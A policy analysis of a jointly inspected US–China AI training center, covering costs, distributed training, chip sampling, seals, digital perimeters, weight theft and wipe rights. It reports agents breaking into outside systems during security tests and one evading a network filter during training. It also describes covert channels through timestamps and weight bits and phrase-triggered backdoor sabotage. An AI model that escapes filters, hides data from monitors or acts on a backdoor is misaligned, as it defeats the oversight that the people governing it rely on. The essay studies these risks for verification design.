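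Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion, which suggests about $8 billion for 100,000 H100-equivalents with similar equipment. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the world's leading cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. The 2026 figure already looks low, since Horinger cost more than that and has only about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Joint guards, duplicate inspection teams and checking machines would add to the cost of a shared center. Governments can afford an $8 billion project, and the same paper mentions European plans for five public sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each.

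According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, builders take the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years. Quartz (2026) reported a target of 12 months for Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt. A jointly inspected building would probably take longer, because inspectors from both states would want to examine the equipment closely while workers install the racks and connect the network. Epoch AI usually assumes 150 days for this stage, from a finished roof to the start of operations.

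The delay matters because the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a center that matched the largest site when construction began would have less than a tenth of the largest site's capacity two years later. When Epoch AI introduced its database of data centers, it projected that the biggest training run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years, 25 times the shared center's 100,000. The shared center would train frontier models only if the agreement held back everyone else or the members kept enlarging the center.

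### Spreading one run over several sites

States could also divide a training run among several buildings. Companies already do this, mainly because a single site cannot get enough electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 in more than one data center, though the companies have not published the distances between the sites.

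The usual way to train a model across several sites is to give each site a full copy of the model and a different part of the training data. Each copy learns separately, and then the sites combine their adjustments to the weights. If a model has a trillion weights and each adjustment takes two bytes, a site has to send two terabytes in each exchange. That takes 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, or 16 seconds at one terabit per second. If a training step takes 20 seconds, exchanging after every step is impractical on the slower line. With one exchange every 500 steps, or about every three hours, the chips on that line would spend 14 percent of their time waiting.

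If the copies exchange adjustments less often, they drift apart and the result may be worse. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) argues that training should stay as close as possible to constant synchronization, and proposes special network hardware that combines the adjustments as they travel between sites. Published tests over long distances have involved fairly small models. The same paper mentions INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights trained across three continents. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds the results promising mainly for models with a few billion weights. Large companies with private fiber-optic cables can probably do much better.

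If a shared center were spread across buildings in several countries, no single host could seize or shut down all the chips. But with the usual training method, every building would hold a complete copy of the weights, so the states would have more places to guard. They could instead divide the model so that no building held all of it. *PowerScale* (2026) reports that Microsoft's "AI superfactory" divides models across sites, but warns that the technique needs constant, fast communication and works badly over ordinary long-distance networks. Training across sites is even harder when they have different owners. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes how firewalls and incompatible software hinder institutions that train a model together, and rival states would add recorders and inspectors to every connection.

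A state could also use distributed training to avoid the shared center. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would have the same capacity as the center, so the state could try to repeat the 145-day run at home. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. Harack and colleagues plan for the worst case, in which dividing a run among distant sites costs almost no efficiency. If that case holds, a shared center can provide a legal place for large runs but cannot make illegal ones impractical.

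### Tools and the internet

Sealing the building is easiest early in training, when a model learns to predict text from a fixed collection that couriers can deliver. Later, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. For example, the model might try to repair a computer program by searching the documentation, changing the code, running it and trying again, and another program scores the result. The most useful tools for many tasks are outside the data center, including websites, online services and other AI models.

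Harack and colleagues warn about data passing in and out through a model's tools. The same problem arises in training, and their scheme alone cannot verify training that involves such tool use. This is probably the hardest technical limit on a shared training center.

Limiting outgoing requests protects the model's weights fairly well but does almost nothing to protect small secrets. If the model makes ten million requests a day and someone finds a way to hide 100 bits in each, perhaps through the choice of search words, they could send out a billion bits a day. At that rate, stealing the trillion-weight model's weights, which take up 16 trillion bits, would take about 44 years. But a ten-page description of a new training method, at 240,000 bits, would get out in about 20 seconds, and a 256-bit encryption key would need only three requests.

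Incoming replies cause a different problem, because whatever the model reads during training becomes part of its training data. The plan that the states approved then no longer describes everything that shaped the model. The model could also query a more powerful AI system and learn from the answers. Part of its ability would then come from computing done elsewhere, perhaps in a forbidden run on hidden chips. The center's FLOP count, though accurate for its own chips, would not include that computing.

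A website may reply differently to the same request later, which would normally make it impossible to repeat a training segment. If the gateway stores each reply and makes a commitment to it, the checking machines can repeat the calculation using the stored copy. This confirms what the model received, but not whether the reply contained a hidden message or came from a forbidden model.

The safest solution is to keep the tools inside the data center, including programming software, databases, a saved copy of part of the web and any AI models that grade the answers. This should work well for programming and mathematics, where a program can often score an answer without outside help. It suits tasks that depend on current news or the reactions of real people less well. Developers can simulate an online shop or a company's network, but the model may learn the peculiarities of the simulation instead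 of the skill. Each added tool also gives both states more software to inspect.

A compromise would be to bring in a new collection of web pages each day for the model to search, while letting nothing out. Both states could scan the pages beforehand, but there would be too many for people to read, so they would have to rely on software, and some unapproved material might still get through. The model also could not practice anything that requires sending a message out, such as negotiating with a customer.

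A data center's boundary also has to stop the model itself from reaching outside systems. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) had broken into outside organizations' systems during security tests. OpenAI also reported that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. These incidents happened even though the companies were guarding their own systems and had strong reasons to contain their agents.

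If an American model sent data out of a shared center, the incident could cause an international crisis, because Chinese inspectors would have to decide whether the leak was an accident or a disguised theft. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that checkable records could settle claims about incidents during training, such as a model's attempt to cheat on its tests. In this case, the records could show what the model sent and when, but they might not show whether an engineer had trained it to send the data.

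A sealed center could train strong models for programming, mathematics and scientific reasoning, but it would be less suited to training agents that have to operate in the outside world. The states could let developers add those skills at home after the weights leave the center, but they could not then jointly inspect an important part of training.

### Experiments, later training and service to users

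What the agreement forbids determines how much other work has to move to the shared data center. Developers do many smaller runs to test ideas before and after a big one, and Abecassis and colleagues stress that staying at the frontier takes continuous research as well as the occasional large model. Under a simple cap on FLOP, these experiments could stay in developers' own data centers. A hundred of them at 10²⁴ FLOP each would use as much computing as one run at the cap. But experiments also reveal more efficient methods, which make models trained below the cap more capable.

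A rule about dangerous abilities would also have to cover later training. Small changes to a finished model take relatively little computing power, and Harack and colleagues consider them nearly impossible to control fully once copies of the weights are widespread. The states would therefore have to keep the weights in a few secured places and make all changes there. The same would apply to models that keep learning while people use them. Researchers have had some success in making models that are very hard to train further, but this resistance would also prevent the center's testers from exposing hidden skills through further training and stop users from correcting faults.

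Answering users' prompts is the strongest candidate for work that each member keeps in its own country. Abecassis and colleagues explain that the cost of training is concentrated and does not depend on how many people use the model, while the cost of answering prompts grows with the number of users in each country. It therefore makes sense to share training and leave answering prompts to each member. However, their proposal is for middle powers that cooperate with one another, and such partners have less reason than rivals to worry about who holds the model's weights.

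If rivals insisted that the weights stay in the shared center, the center would also have to answer users' prompts. OpenAI's entire fleet, which both trains models and serves users, has 17 times the capacity of the center in the example. Companies and government offices would also have to send their prompts to a building that a rival helps to guard. Harack and colleagues consider the use of models generally harder to regulate than their development, partly because it involves so much private information.

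They suggest a middle course in which national data centers may run only approved models. Equipment at each site would compare a model's digital fingerprint with that of the version that passed the tests, so inspectors would not need to know what users asked. For the armed forces, they describe a more speculative arrangement. Large-scale training would take place at known sites, while small data centers in shipping containers at secret locations would only run finished models. A state that left the agreement would put its training capacity at risk of attack but could expect to keep much of the computing power its forces relied on. Its rival would then have less reason to strike first.

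## How rival states could inspect the building and its machines

Joint inspection of the shared center of 100,000 H100-equivalents would start before the building existed and continue for as long as the center ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to check AI hardware, rates inspections of data centers as possible today, though they take a lot of staff. The survey also describes a four-level scale for AI audits. Two rivals would want something close to the top level, which includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and monitoring designed to catch active deception, but the researchers who devised the scale consider that level not yet feasible.

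### The site and the walls

Inspectors would first survey the site for old cables, pipes and tunnels, and map the power and fiber lines. They would also check what is nearby, because a neighboring building could hold equipment that picks up stray signals. After a good survey they can conclude that the site is clean that day, but someone could dig a tunnel later, so the states would probably want open land around the building, with sensors in the ground. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites, which would also keep foreign inspectors away from the host state's military bases.

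Taking over an existing building would save construction time, but Harack and colleagues warn that verifying every inch of it could use up some of the time saved. In a new building, inspectors can see inside each wall before workers close it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already visits nuclear plants during construction and compares them with the declared plans to check for hidden rooms or pipes. As a supplementary measure, Baker and colleagues suggest the same for data centers, where a hidden room could hold undeclared chips.

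Such checks are good at finding rooms and ducts, but a small device inside a concrete slab is much harder to find, as the United States learned in Moscow. In 1979 a Soviet contractor began building a new American embassy there. The contractor cast much of the concrete off site, where no American was watching. The Americans expected to find and remove any listening devices later, but Soviet engineers had built devices into the structure itself. In 1985 the Americans sent the Soviet workers away, and the building stood unfinished for years while officials in Washington argued about demolishing it. The Soviet security service handed over plans of the devices in 1991, but the Americans could not tell whether the plans were complete. American workers eventually replaced the top two floors with four secure ones, using materials from the United States, and the staff moved in during 2000.

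The mistake at the embassy was to leave the search until after construction. The same mistake could be made with a data center, because builders often receive power units, cooling units and whole racks of servers already assembled. Inspectors from both states would have to watch the assembly in the factories as well, or the builders would have to assemble the parts on site, which would take longer. The shared center would have one advantage over the embassy, since both states would have inspectors there from the first day and either could stop the work.

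Stopping work is expensive, however. If the states spread the center's cost of about $8 billion over five years of use, each day of delay costs them about $4.4 million. Sixty inspectors at $500,000 a year each, including housing and travel, would cost $30 million a year, about as much as one week of delay.

### Buying chips and destroying some of them

When the chips arrive, inspectors want to know whether the chips are the declared model, how fast they are and whether anyone has altered them. A state that designs its own chips could understate their speed. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a new chip with a known one, or calculating its speed from its circuits and measured clock rate.

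To look for alterations, the states would have to take apart a random sample of the chips. So that neither side could steer the choice, each could hand over a secret random number in a sealed envelope once the whole delivery is in storage. They would then open both envelopes and use the sum to select the serial numbers. If the manufacturer also supplied the center from its ordinary production, without knowing which chips would go there, it would have to alter other customers' chips too to be sure of altering the center's.

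In the laboratory, engineers strip a chip layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Semiconductor companies already use this method to study faults and settle patent disputes. Baker and colleagues explain that the engineers must then check whether the circuits match the design the manufacturer declared and, separately, whether that design contains a backdoor. The second check requires the designer to disclose the design. Harack and colleagues think a complete map of a leading chip is possible in theory but are unsure whether it is feasible in practice.

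Suppose the laboratory recognizes every altered chip it examines. For a delivery of 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, the chance of finding at least one altered chip would be:

| Altered chips in the delivery | 300 destroyed ($9 million) | 3,000 destroyed ($90 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 26% | 95% |
| 10 | 3% | 26% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 3% |

Destroying a small sample of chips to inspect them would add little to the center's cost. But the states would have to destroy 95,000 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single altered one, so sampling offers almost no protection against a few chips designed to spy on neighboring chips.

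Scanning is also slow, since an advanced chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up the work by taking many copies of a chip, stripping each to a different layer and scanning them all at once. This works well for learning the design but much less well for finding altered chips, because the engineers see only one layer of each copy. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips were altered and the change showed in only one layer out of 100, a sample of 300 would reveal it about 3 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent if every layer of each chip were scanned. The laboratory could instead scan only the part of each chip that handles security.

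The monitoring equipment needs the same scrutiny, because a power sensor or network recorder could itself be a spying device. This equipment is much easier to inspect than an AI chip. Baker and colleagues propose that both states use one published design that is as simple as possible. The states would watch the devices being made, scan the finished ones and take a random sample apart. They could install anywhere from one device per rack to one per chip, depending on the precision they want.

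Bugs can go unnoticed for years even in simple machines. In 1984 the US National Security Agency shipped home the office equipment from the old American embassy in Moscow and found Soviet bugs in 16 electric typewriters, where they recorded what the typists wrote. The first had been there for about eight years. Earlier searches had missed the bugs, which were found by X-raying the machines in an American laboratory. The Americans could compare the suspect typewriters with clean ones and keep them for as long as they liked. Inspectors at a shared data center would have neither advantage if the rival's industry were the only supplier of a part.

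### Installation and seals

As workers install the servers, inspectors compare serial numbers with the register and trace the cables against the wiring plan. They should then be able to say that the declared machines are in the declared places. Both states would have to agree on how closely the inspectors may look, because inspection could reveal the hardware's vulnerabilities, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out.

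A serial number alone is weak evidence that a machine is genuine. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 American indictment accusing three men connected with the server company Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the charges, the conspirators set up non-working replicas of the missing servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

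Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to know in advance who will accompany them, examine the labels for tampering and check that the machines run. A stronger test is to switch a chip on and have it answer a challenge with its secret key, though this still relies on a chip feature. Inspectors would have an easier job at a shared center than at a smuggler's warehouse, because they could follow each crate from the storeroom to the rack.

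Inspectors could still overlook a tiny transmitter inside a power supply or a cable plug. Harack and colleagues point out that this problem keeps getting worse as electronics shrink. To show that a data center has only its declared connections, the states have to establish that no other part in it can send a signal and that nobody can bring in a transmitter later, even with a small drone.

Once a server passes inspection, the states seal it. The seal only needs to show whether someone has opened the server. Harack and colleagues mention a simple way to mark chips by applying adhesive glitter and photographing it. The flakes settle in a random pattern that is very hard to reproduce, so an inspector can check for tampering by comparing the pattern with the photograph. They add that most tamper-evident measures would have no effect on the Prover's security, which should make them among the easiest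 parts of inspection to agree on.

Sealing every server would take a large number of seals. With eight chips to a server, the center would have 12,500 servers. At one seal each, that is more than half the number of seals the IAEA has in nuclear facilities around the world, which is more than 23,000 according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The states could seal whole racks instead, but inspectors would then have to break a rack's seal for each repair and recheck everything inside.

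### Watching the gates and the machines

After installation, inspectors would mostly guard what they have already examined. The IAEA does this largely with equipment, including more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors worldwide. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one is seen by the other. Each camera would also sign its pictures with its own key, since software can now replace a live feed with a convincing fake. A laser scanner beside the camera would give a forger a second system to deceive. Cameras made to the IAEA's standard are not commercially available.

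Baker and colleagues treat cameras as a supplement. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) write in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors will probably need chips that log their own activity to detect a forbidden training run. A shared center could use off-chip recorders and sensors instead.

Harack and colleagues propose adding thermal, acoustic and vibration sensors, so that anyone tampering would have to fool several systems at once. Sensors can also leak secrets. A power meter that takes 1,000 readings a second can reveal data from a chip even when confidential computing protects it. To limit such leaks, the center could release only readings averaged over a large group of machines. These averages would still give a good estimate of total computing, but they might hide a short secret job on a few chips.

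Rival states could post inspectors at a data center's gates to monitor the people and goods entering it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at missile sites under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and continued to assemble the SS-25, a permitted missile with a stage that looked much like one of the SS-20's from the outside. The treaty allowed up to 30 American inspectors to watch the plant's gates around the clock for 13 years. Soviet inspectors did the same at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah.

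The inspectors had no right to enter the workshops. They measured the vehicles that came out, looked into those large enough to hold a banned missile and used an X-ray machine to examine part of the missile inside its closed canister. They could also have a few canisters opened each year. In 1990 the two sides quarreled over how to use the X-ray machine, and some missiles left the plant unscanned before the dispute ended. Harack and colleagues note that work on the treaty's verification equipment had begun years before the signing, and they expect AI agreements to need similar preparation.

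Votkinsk is good evidence that a rival will accept foreign inspectors at one of its most sensitive plants for many years. It is weaker evidence that guarding the gates would be enough at a data center, because the inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for an object many meters long. An AI chip fits in a backpack, a storage drive fits in a pocket, and data can leave through a fiber-optic cable. Guards at a shared center would have to search every person and bag, and would still need a separate system to monitor the cables.

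The INF limit of 30 inspectors gives an idea of the staff needed. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people, allowing for leave and illness, so 30 inspectors can fill six posts. At a shared center, these might be the main gate, the loading dock, the camera room, the network room and two repair teams. Constant inspection of private business also has precedents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that American slaughterhouses may not operate unless government inspectors are present.

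### Repairs and upgrades

Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to be busiest at the start, then to return for random checks, when the Verifier demands it, and whenever the Prover wants to replace or rearrange equipment. In a center of this size, the Prover would constantly be replacing or rearranging equipment. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, the shared center would replace 450 chips a year, or slightly more than one a day. This figure is low for planning because it comes from one small fleet and leaves out power supplies, cables, drives and fans. At ten times the rate, there would be 12 replacements a day.

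Each repair undoes part of the earlier inspection, because someone breaks a seal, brings in tools and installs a part that was not in the original sample. Meanwhile, the engineers waiting for the machine want the job finished quickly. The failed chip may still hold data, so the center can't simply send it back to the manufacturer. A Prover could also cause a breakdown on purpose to get a technician to a particular rack at a particular time.

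The states could remove much of this opportunity by buying several years of spares with the first delivery. The spares would go through the same random sampling and then into a sealed storeroom, and inspectors would choose the replacement for each repair at random. At the lower failure rate, a five-year supply would be 2,250 chips and cost about $68 million.

The center could also save up its repairs. If it left every failed chip in place during the 145-day training run, it would lose 179 chips at the lower failure rate and almost 1,800 at the higher one. A dead chip often disables its whole server, so with eight chips to a server, the center would lose 1.4 percent of its capacity at the lower rate and up to 14 percent at the higher one. Waiting until the end of the run is practical only if failures are rare. A weekly repair day with inspectors from both states would be a reasonable compromise.

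Upgrades would raise the same problem on a larger scale. If the members replaced all 100,000 chips over four years, they would install 25,000 a year, or 68 a day, many times the number of repairs at the lower failure rate. Old spares would be useless for a new type of chip. The laboratory would have to study the new design, and the inspectors would need new recorders for faster cables and new estimates of normal power use. If the members refused to upgrade, they would keep a building they understood well, but its chips would fall behind the most advanced ones.

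Software changes even more often than hardware, and Britain has tried a similar approach to inspecting it. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei, which supplied much of Britain's telephone network, opened a center near Oxford where security-cleared British staff could examine its products and source code. Huawei paid for the center, and from 2014 a board led by British security officials oversaw it. In 2018 and 2019 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks from Huawei's equipment.

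British officials thought the faults they found came from poor engineering, not from interference by the Chinese state. One product contained 70 complete copies of the same encryption library, in four different versions. More fundamentally, the staff could not reliably confirm that the code they had read was the code running in the network, because Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software did not give repeatable results. In 2020 new American sanctions forced Huawei to change its chip suppliers. British officials concluded that they could no longer expect to vouch for the new equipment, and the government ordered Huawei out of the country's 5G networks by 2027.

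Huawei had good reason to cooperate because it wanted British customers, yet in almost a decade a few dozen specialists could provide only limited assurance. Unlike those specialists, the members of a shared center could choose the software. Baker and colleagues compare the Linux operating system, which has millions of lines of code and more than 1,000 known flaws from recent years, with small programs that separate users on one machine and can be as short as tens of thousands of lines. Both states could read a program that small, build it together from the agreed code and check that their copies were identical. They could not do this for all the software that AI developers use and change every week, so they would have to confine that software to places where it could do little damage.

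### The digital perimeter

The last barrier is what Harack and colleagues call a digital perimeter, a boundary that data cannot cross without both sides noticing. It depends on all the earlier inspections, because even a perfect recorder on the main cable would miss data sent by a radio hidden in a server. Harack and colleagues describe four ways to build such a perimeter.

The simplest arrangement to describe is an air gap, where the data center has no connection to the outside and couriers bring in the data. Cutting the cables is easy, but the states also have to stop information from leaving by radio waves, by sound, or with people who might carry or remember it. Harack and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could reliably verify an air-gapped facility, since the monitoring equipment also needs a way to report what it finds.

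In the second form, the cables stay connected and special hardware records all the traffic. One recorder sits at the edge of the building and others sit at the edge of each pod, so a cheater would have to defeat at least two of them to hide a message sent from a pod to the outside world. If the states cannot agree on a recorder they both trust, each could install its own, and they could perhaps add a third from another country, as with the three clusters in the checking room. A mismatch between the recorders' commitments would raise an alarm.

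In the third form, gateways at the boundary use a key from each state to encrypt everything that leaves, such as a finished model awaiting its tests, so a stolen copy is useless without both keys. This is less suited to a service that answers users' prompts, because both states would have to take part in decrypting every answer, probably through an automatic system that would itself need protection.

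The fourth form combines recording with double encryption. The records make secret copying harder, and the encryption protects any copy that still gets out. This looks like the best choice for a shared training center, although it has the most equipment to inspect and repair.

Harack and colleagues end their list by warning that even someone who inspects all the data crossing the boundary will not know its full meaning. A sender could hide a message in the last digits of a calculation or in recorded times. If a computer stamps each reply with the time to a millionth of a second, the last three digits can carry almost ten bits, and no inspector would find them odd. The gateway could remove this channel by rounding the times and sending replies on a fixed schedule, but this would slow the service.

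Hidden data is harder to remove from large files. Someone could hide one bit in the last digit of each weight in a trillion-weight model, probably with little effect on how the model behaves. Those bits would add up to 125 gigabytes, enough for a second model with more than 60 billion weights. The gateway would record an approved model leaving the building with both states' consent. The checking machines could find the hidden model only by repeating the training exactly enough to reproduce every last digit as it should have been.

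## Protecting model weights and state secrets on shared premises

Joint inspection would bring American and Chinese staff within a few steps of the machines that hold each other's most valuable models. A shared center would also keep those models in one place known to both governments. If either state trained military or intelligence models there, its rival might learn about those too.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) argues that the United States must build, secure and control the most advanced AI itself. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They write that the Chinese state has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company. They want new data centers with security designed in from the start, linked to operations that disrupt rival projects abroad. A center shared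 with China could not be linked to such operations. If Chinese intelligence can already steal from American companies at a distance, it could probably steal more with its own inspectors in the building, and Chinese officials could raise the same concern about American intelligence.

American policy has already moved toward restricting foreign access to AI models. In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two latest models, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic complied by switching them off for all customers. If the US government would not let foreigners send prompts to a model, it would need a very good reason to let Chinese inspectors guard the machines that store it.

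The objection covers four dangers: theft of weights and training methods, sabotage of a model, exposure of the Verifier's secret tests, and an attack on the building or its power supply. Each danger has its own defenses, and all these defenses depend on how well anyone can secure a data center today.

### How secure data centers are now

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at RAND, defines the five levels usually used to rate how well model weights are protected. A company at level 3 should be able to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and one at level 5 should be able to stop even a top-priority operation by the most capable states. A shared center would need level 5, because its own members would be among the most likely attackers.

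No AI company seems to be close to that. In December 2026 EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* relayed a Financial Times story that security reviews had put both companies at or just below the third level of a five-level scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, gives a similar estimate. It also mentions reports that an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model in April 2026, though using a model is much less serious than copying its weights. In 2025 Harack and colleagues wrote that nobody believed any civilian AI data center could withstand a serious attack by a capable state, and that fixing this would take years of intense work.

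Government control alone would not solve the problem. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), said that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours during testing, the Associated Press reports. Attackers are also getting better tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which two OpenAI models took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, though no human defenders were monitoring it.

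Work on level 5 has begun. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants whose work covers hacking, physical break-ins, insiders and the supply chain. *Security* (2025), a talk by one of the group's leaders, set the goal of giving American companies the option of level 5 by 2028. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of the requirements and concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware purchases. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program, and IAPS's *After Mythos* calls for the NSA to help data centers that hold frontier weights detect threats.

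*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects companies to need advice from their own intelligence agencies if they want to keep out a foreign state. That help would be awkward at a shared center, because the rival would want to examine every alarm and sensor, which could expose methods the agency can keep secret in a national facility. Scher and Thiergart add that another party would have to be convinced that the security holds against insiders.

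Harack and colleagues suggest that engineers from both states develop the protective technology together, or publish the designs and pay anyone who finds a flaw. Such programs turn up serious problems. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports on a break-in that was part of one. Publishing a design also helps attackers study it, but two rivals are unlikely to accept defenses that only one of them understands.

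### Theft of weights and methods

The main defense against copying is to encrypt every saved copy of the model with one key from each state, so that neither can read it alone. Harack and colleagues mention a stricter version that adds two more keys at the edge of each pod, and another that also gives a neutral party a key.

Requiring more keys to open a model also raises the chance that a lost key will make it unreadable. If each state had a 1 percent chance of losing its key in a given year, a model that needed both keys would have about a 2 percent chance of becoming unreadable. If a third party held a third key and any two keys were enough, the chance would fall to about 0.03 percent. But either state could then open the model with only the third party's help, so two rivals would probably prefer the higher risk of loss.

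Two keys protect a finished model in storage much better than a model in training. The chips have to compute on unencrypted weights, so the weights must be readable somewhere inside the machines for the whole 145-day run. Confidential computing is supposed to hide them there, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) treats its current protection as insufficient for highly sensitive national security settings.

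Separate halls would keep most of the rival's staff away from those machines, since foreign inspectors would enter only by arrangement and with an escort. Distance matters because working computers give off heat, sound and radio signals and draw varying amounts of power, all of which can reveal something about the data. Harack and colleagues suggest leaving at least a few feet between a pod and other equipment, and monitoring every route through which information might leak. Walls and shielding would also help, but nobody could be sure that they had found every route.

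An air gap would shut out most remote hackers but do little to stop theft by people inside. Suppose 300 people have access to the machines, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of agreeing to steal something. The chance that at least one agrees is 26 percent in the first year and 78 percent over five years. The rival, which is the most likely thief, would not need to recruit its own inspectors.

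The usual safeguard is a rule that nobody enters alone. At a shared center, each pair could include one person from each state, and guards could search both on the way out. That would be stricter than what many companies do now. The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race* recounts the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who uploaded more than 1,000 confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account while starting AI companies in China. An American jury convicted him of economic espionage.

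Searches and paired guards would make a theft like Ding's harder, but they can't stop people from remembering what they learn. An engineer couldn't memorize a trillion weights but could explain a method that halves the cost of training in a single conversation. The owner could tell each employee only part of the method and restrict where they work afterwards, though good engineers would refuse the job if the restrictions were too harsh. A shared center would therefore probably leak ideas, even if it could in time protect weights fairly well.

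### Sabotage of a model

Theft leaves the owner with a working model, but sabotage may leave it trusting a faulty one. Someone could tamper with the training so that the model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears in its input, and then gives bad advice or writes faulty software. An army or a bank might use such a model for years before anyone noticed.

One defense is for both states to review the code before it runs. Harack and colleagues propose using automated tests to examine any parts that a state keeps secret, and perhaps human assessors if there is a dispute. But in a long program, a reviewer may miss a deliberate flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake. The rival also learns more about how the owner works with every page of code it reads.

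Re-running random segments is a weak defense against sabotage. A state that wants to hide a large forbidden run has to falsify many segments, but a saboteur may need to alter only one. If the run has 300,000 segments and the checking machines repeat 300 of them, they have a 0.1 percent chance of picking the altered one. The owner could not repeat the whole run at home, because it takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the national cap.

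The center could instead train a copy of the model on each half of the cluster and compare the copies after every step. If the calculations repeated exactly, any tampering with one half would show up at once. But the run would take 290 days instead of 145, and the comparison would not detect poisoned training data, because both copies would train on it. The owner might accept that delay for a model that will run a power grid, but probably not for every model.

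### The Verifier's secret tests

The Verifier would bring secrets into the building too. Leaked test questions would help the Prover cheat, and questions about biological weapons might also contain dangerous knowledge or show how much the Verifier's intelligence services know. Harack and colleagues point out that the two sides' risks are not always equal. The Prover bears most of the risk when a secret military model is checked against a simple, general rule, but both sides have a lot to lose when the tests themselves are secret and expensive.

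Even if confidential computing hides the questions from the Prover's staff, a model must be given a question to answer it, so every test puts the questions on a machine alongside the Prover's model. The Prover, in turn, fears that a hidden question is designed to extract secrets from the model, so it would want the machines to report only a pass or a fail.

With 100 new questions a day, the Verifier would use up 14,500 during a 145-day run. Experts would have to write all of them, and reusing old questions would make each leak more damaging. A checking center that tested only the finished model could use a single set of 100.

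### Attacks on the building and its power

Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that, according to the Gladstone report, an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months to a year, partly because China makes many of the replacement parts and could delay them. The details are secret, so outsiders can't check the figure. If it is roughly right, a six-month stoppage at the shared center would waste about $800 million, with the center's $8 billion cost spread over five years of use.

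The members could reduce this risk by storing spare transformers and cooling parts on site and by bringing in power along two separate routes. Generators for the full load of 100 to 300 megawatts would be expensive, but much smaller ones could keep the locks, cameras and recorders working. If the center saved the model every hour, a power cut would delay training by at most an hour plus the length of the outage.

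These measures would not protect against a missile strike. A member that attacked a pooled center would also destroy its own chips, which is some deterrent, but a state that was falling behind might accept that loss to end its rival's lead. A state outside the agreement would have even less reason not to attack.

### The right to wipe or destroy

If an attack or break-in seems imminent, a model's owner may want to erase it before anyone can take it. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that each state might reserve the right to wipe, or even destroy, every storage device in the building without asking the other state.

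The center could wipe its data quickly by encrypting everything it stores and keeping the keys in a small separate device. Erasing the keys would take less than a second and leave petabytes of data unreadable, whereas overwriting a single 20-terabyte drive at 250 megabytes per second would take about 22 hours. Cutting the power would also clear most of the chips' working memory. Physical destruction is slower, but it would address the fear that some device holds a hidden copy. Replacing the center's 100,000 chips afterward would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each.

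A state needs the right to wipe the center most when the other side has stopped cooperating, so it must be able to use that right alone. But then either state could erase its rival's model on day 140 of a 145-day run, and a state that had just finished its own model would have an obvious motive. A false alarm could also lead a state to wipe the center. If each state had a 1 percent chance per year of doing this, the chance of at least one such wipe in five years would be nearly 10 percent.

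Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, as one safeguard against abuse. This requirement makes sense for pausing a cluster after a suspected violation. It would defeat the purpose of an emergency wipe, because a state that had just broken into the other's hall would refuse to approve the wipe.

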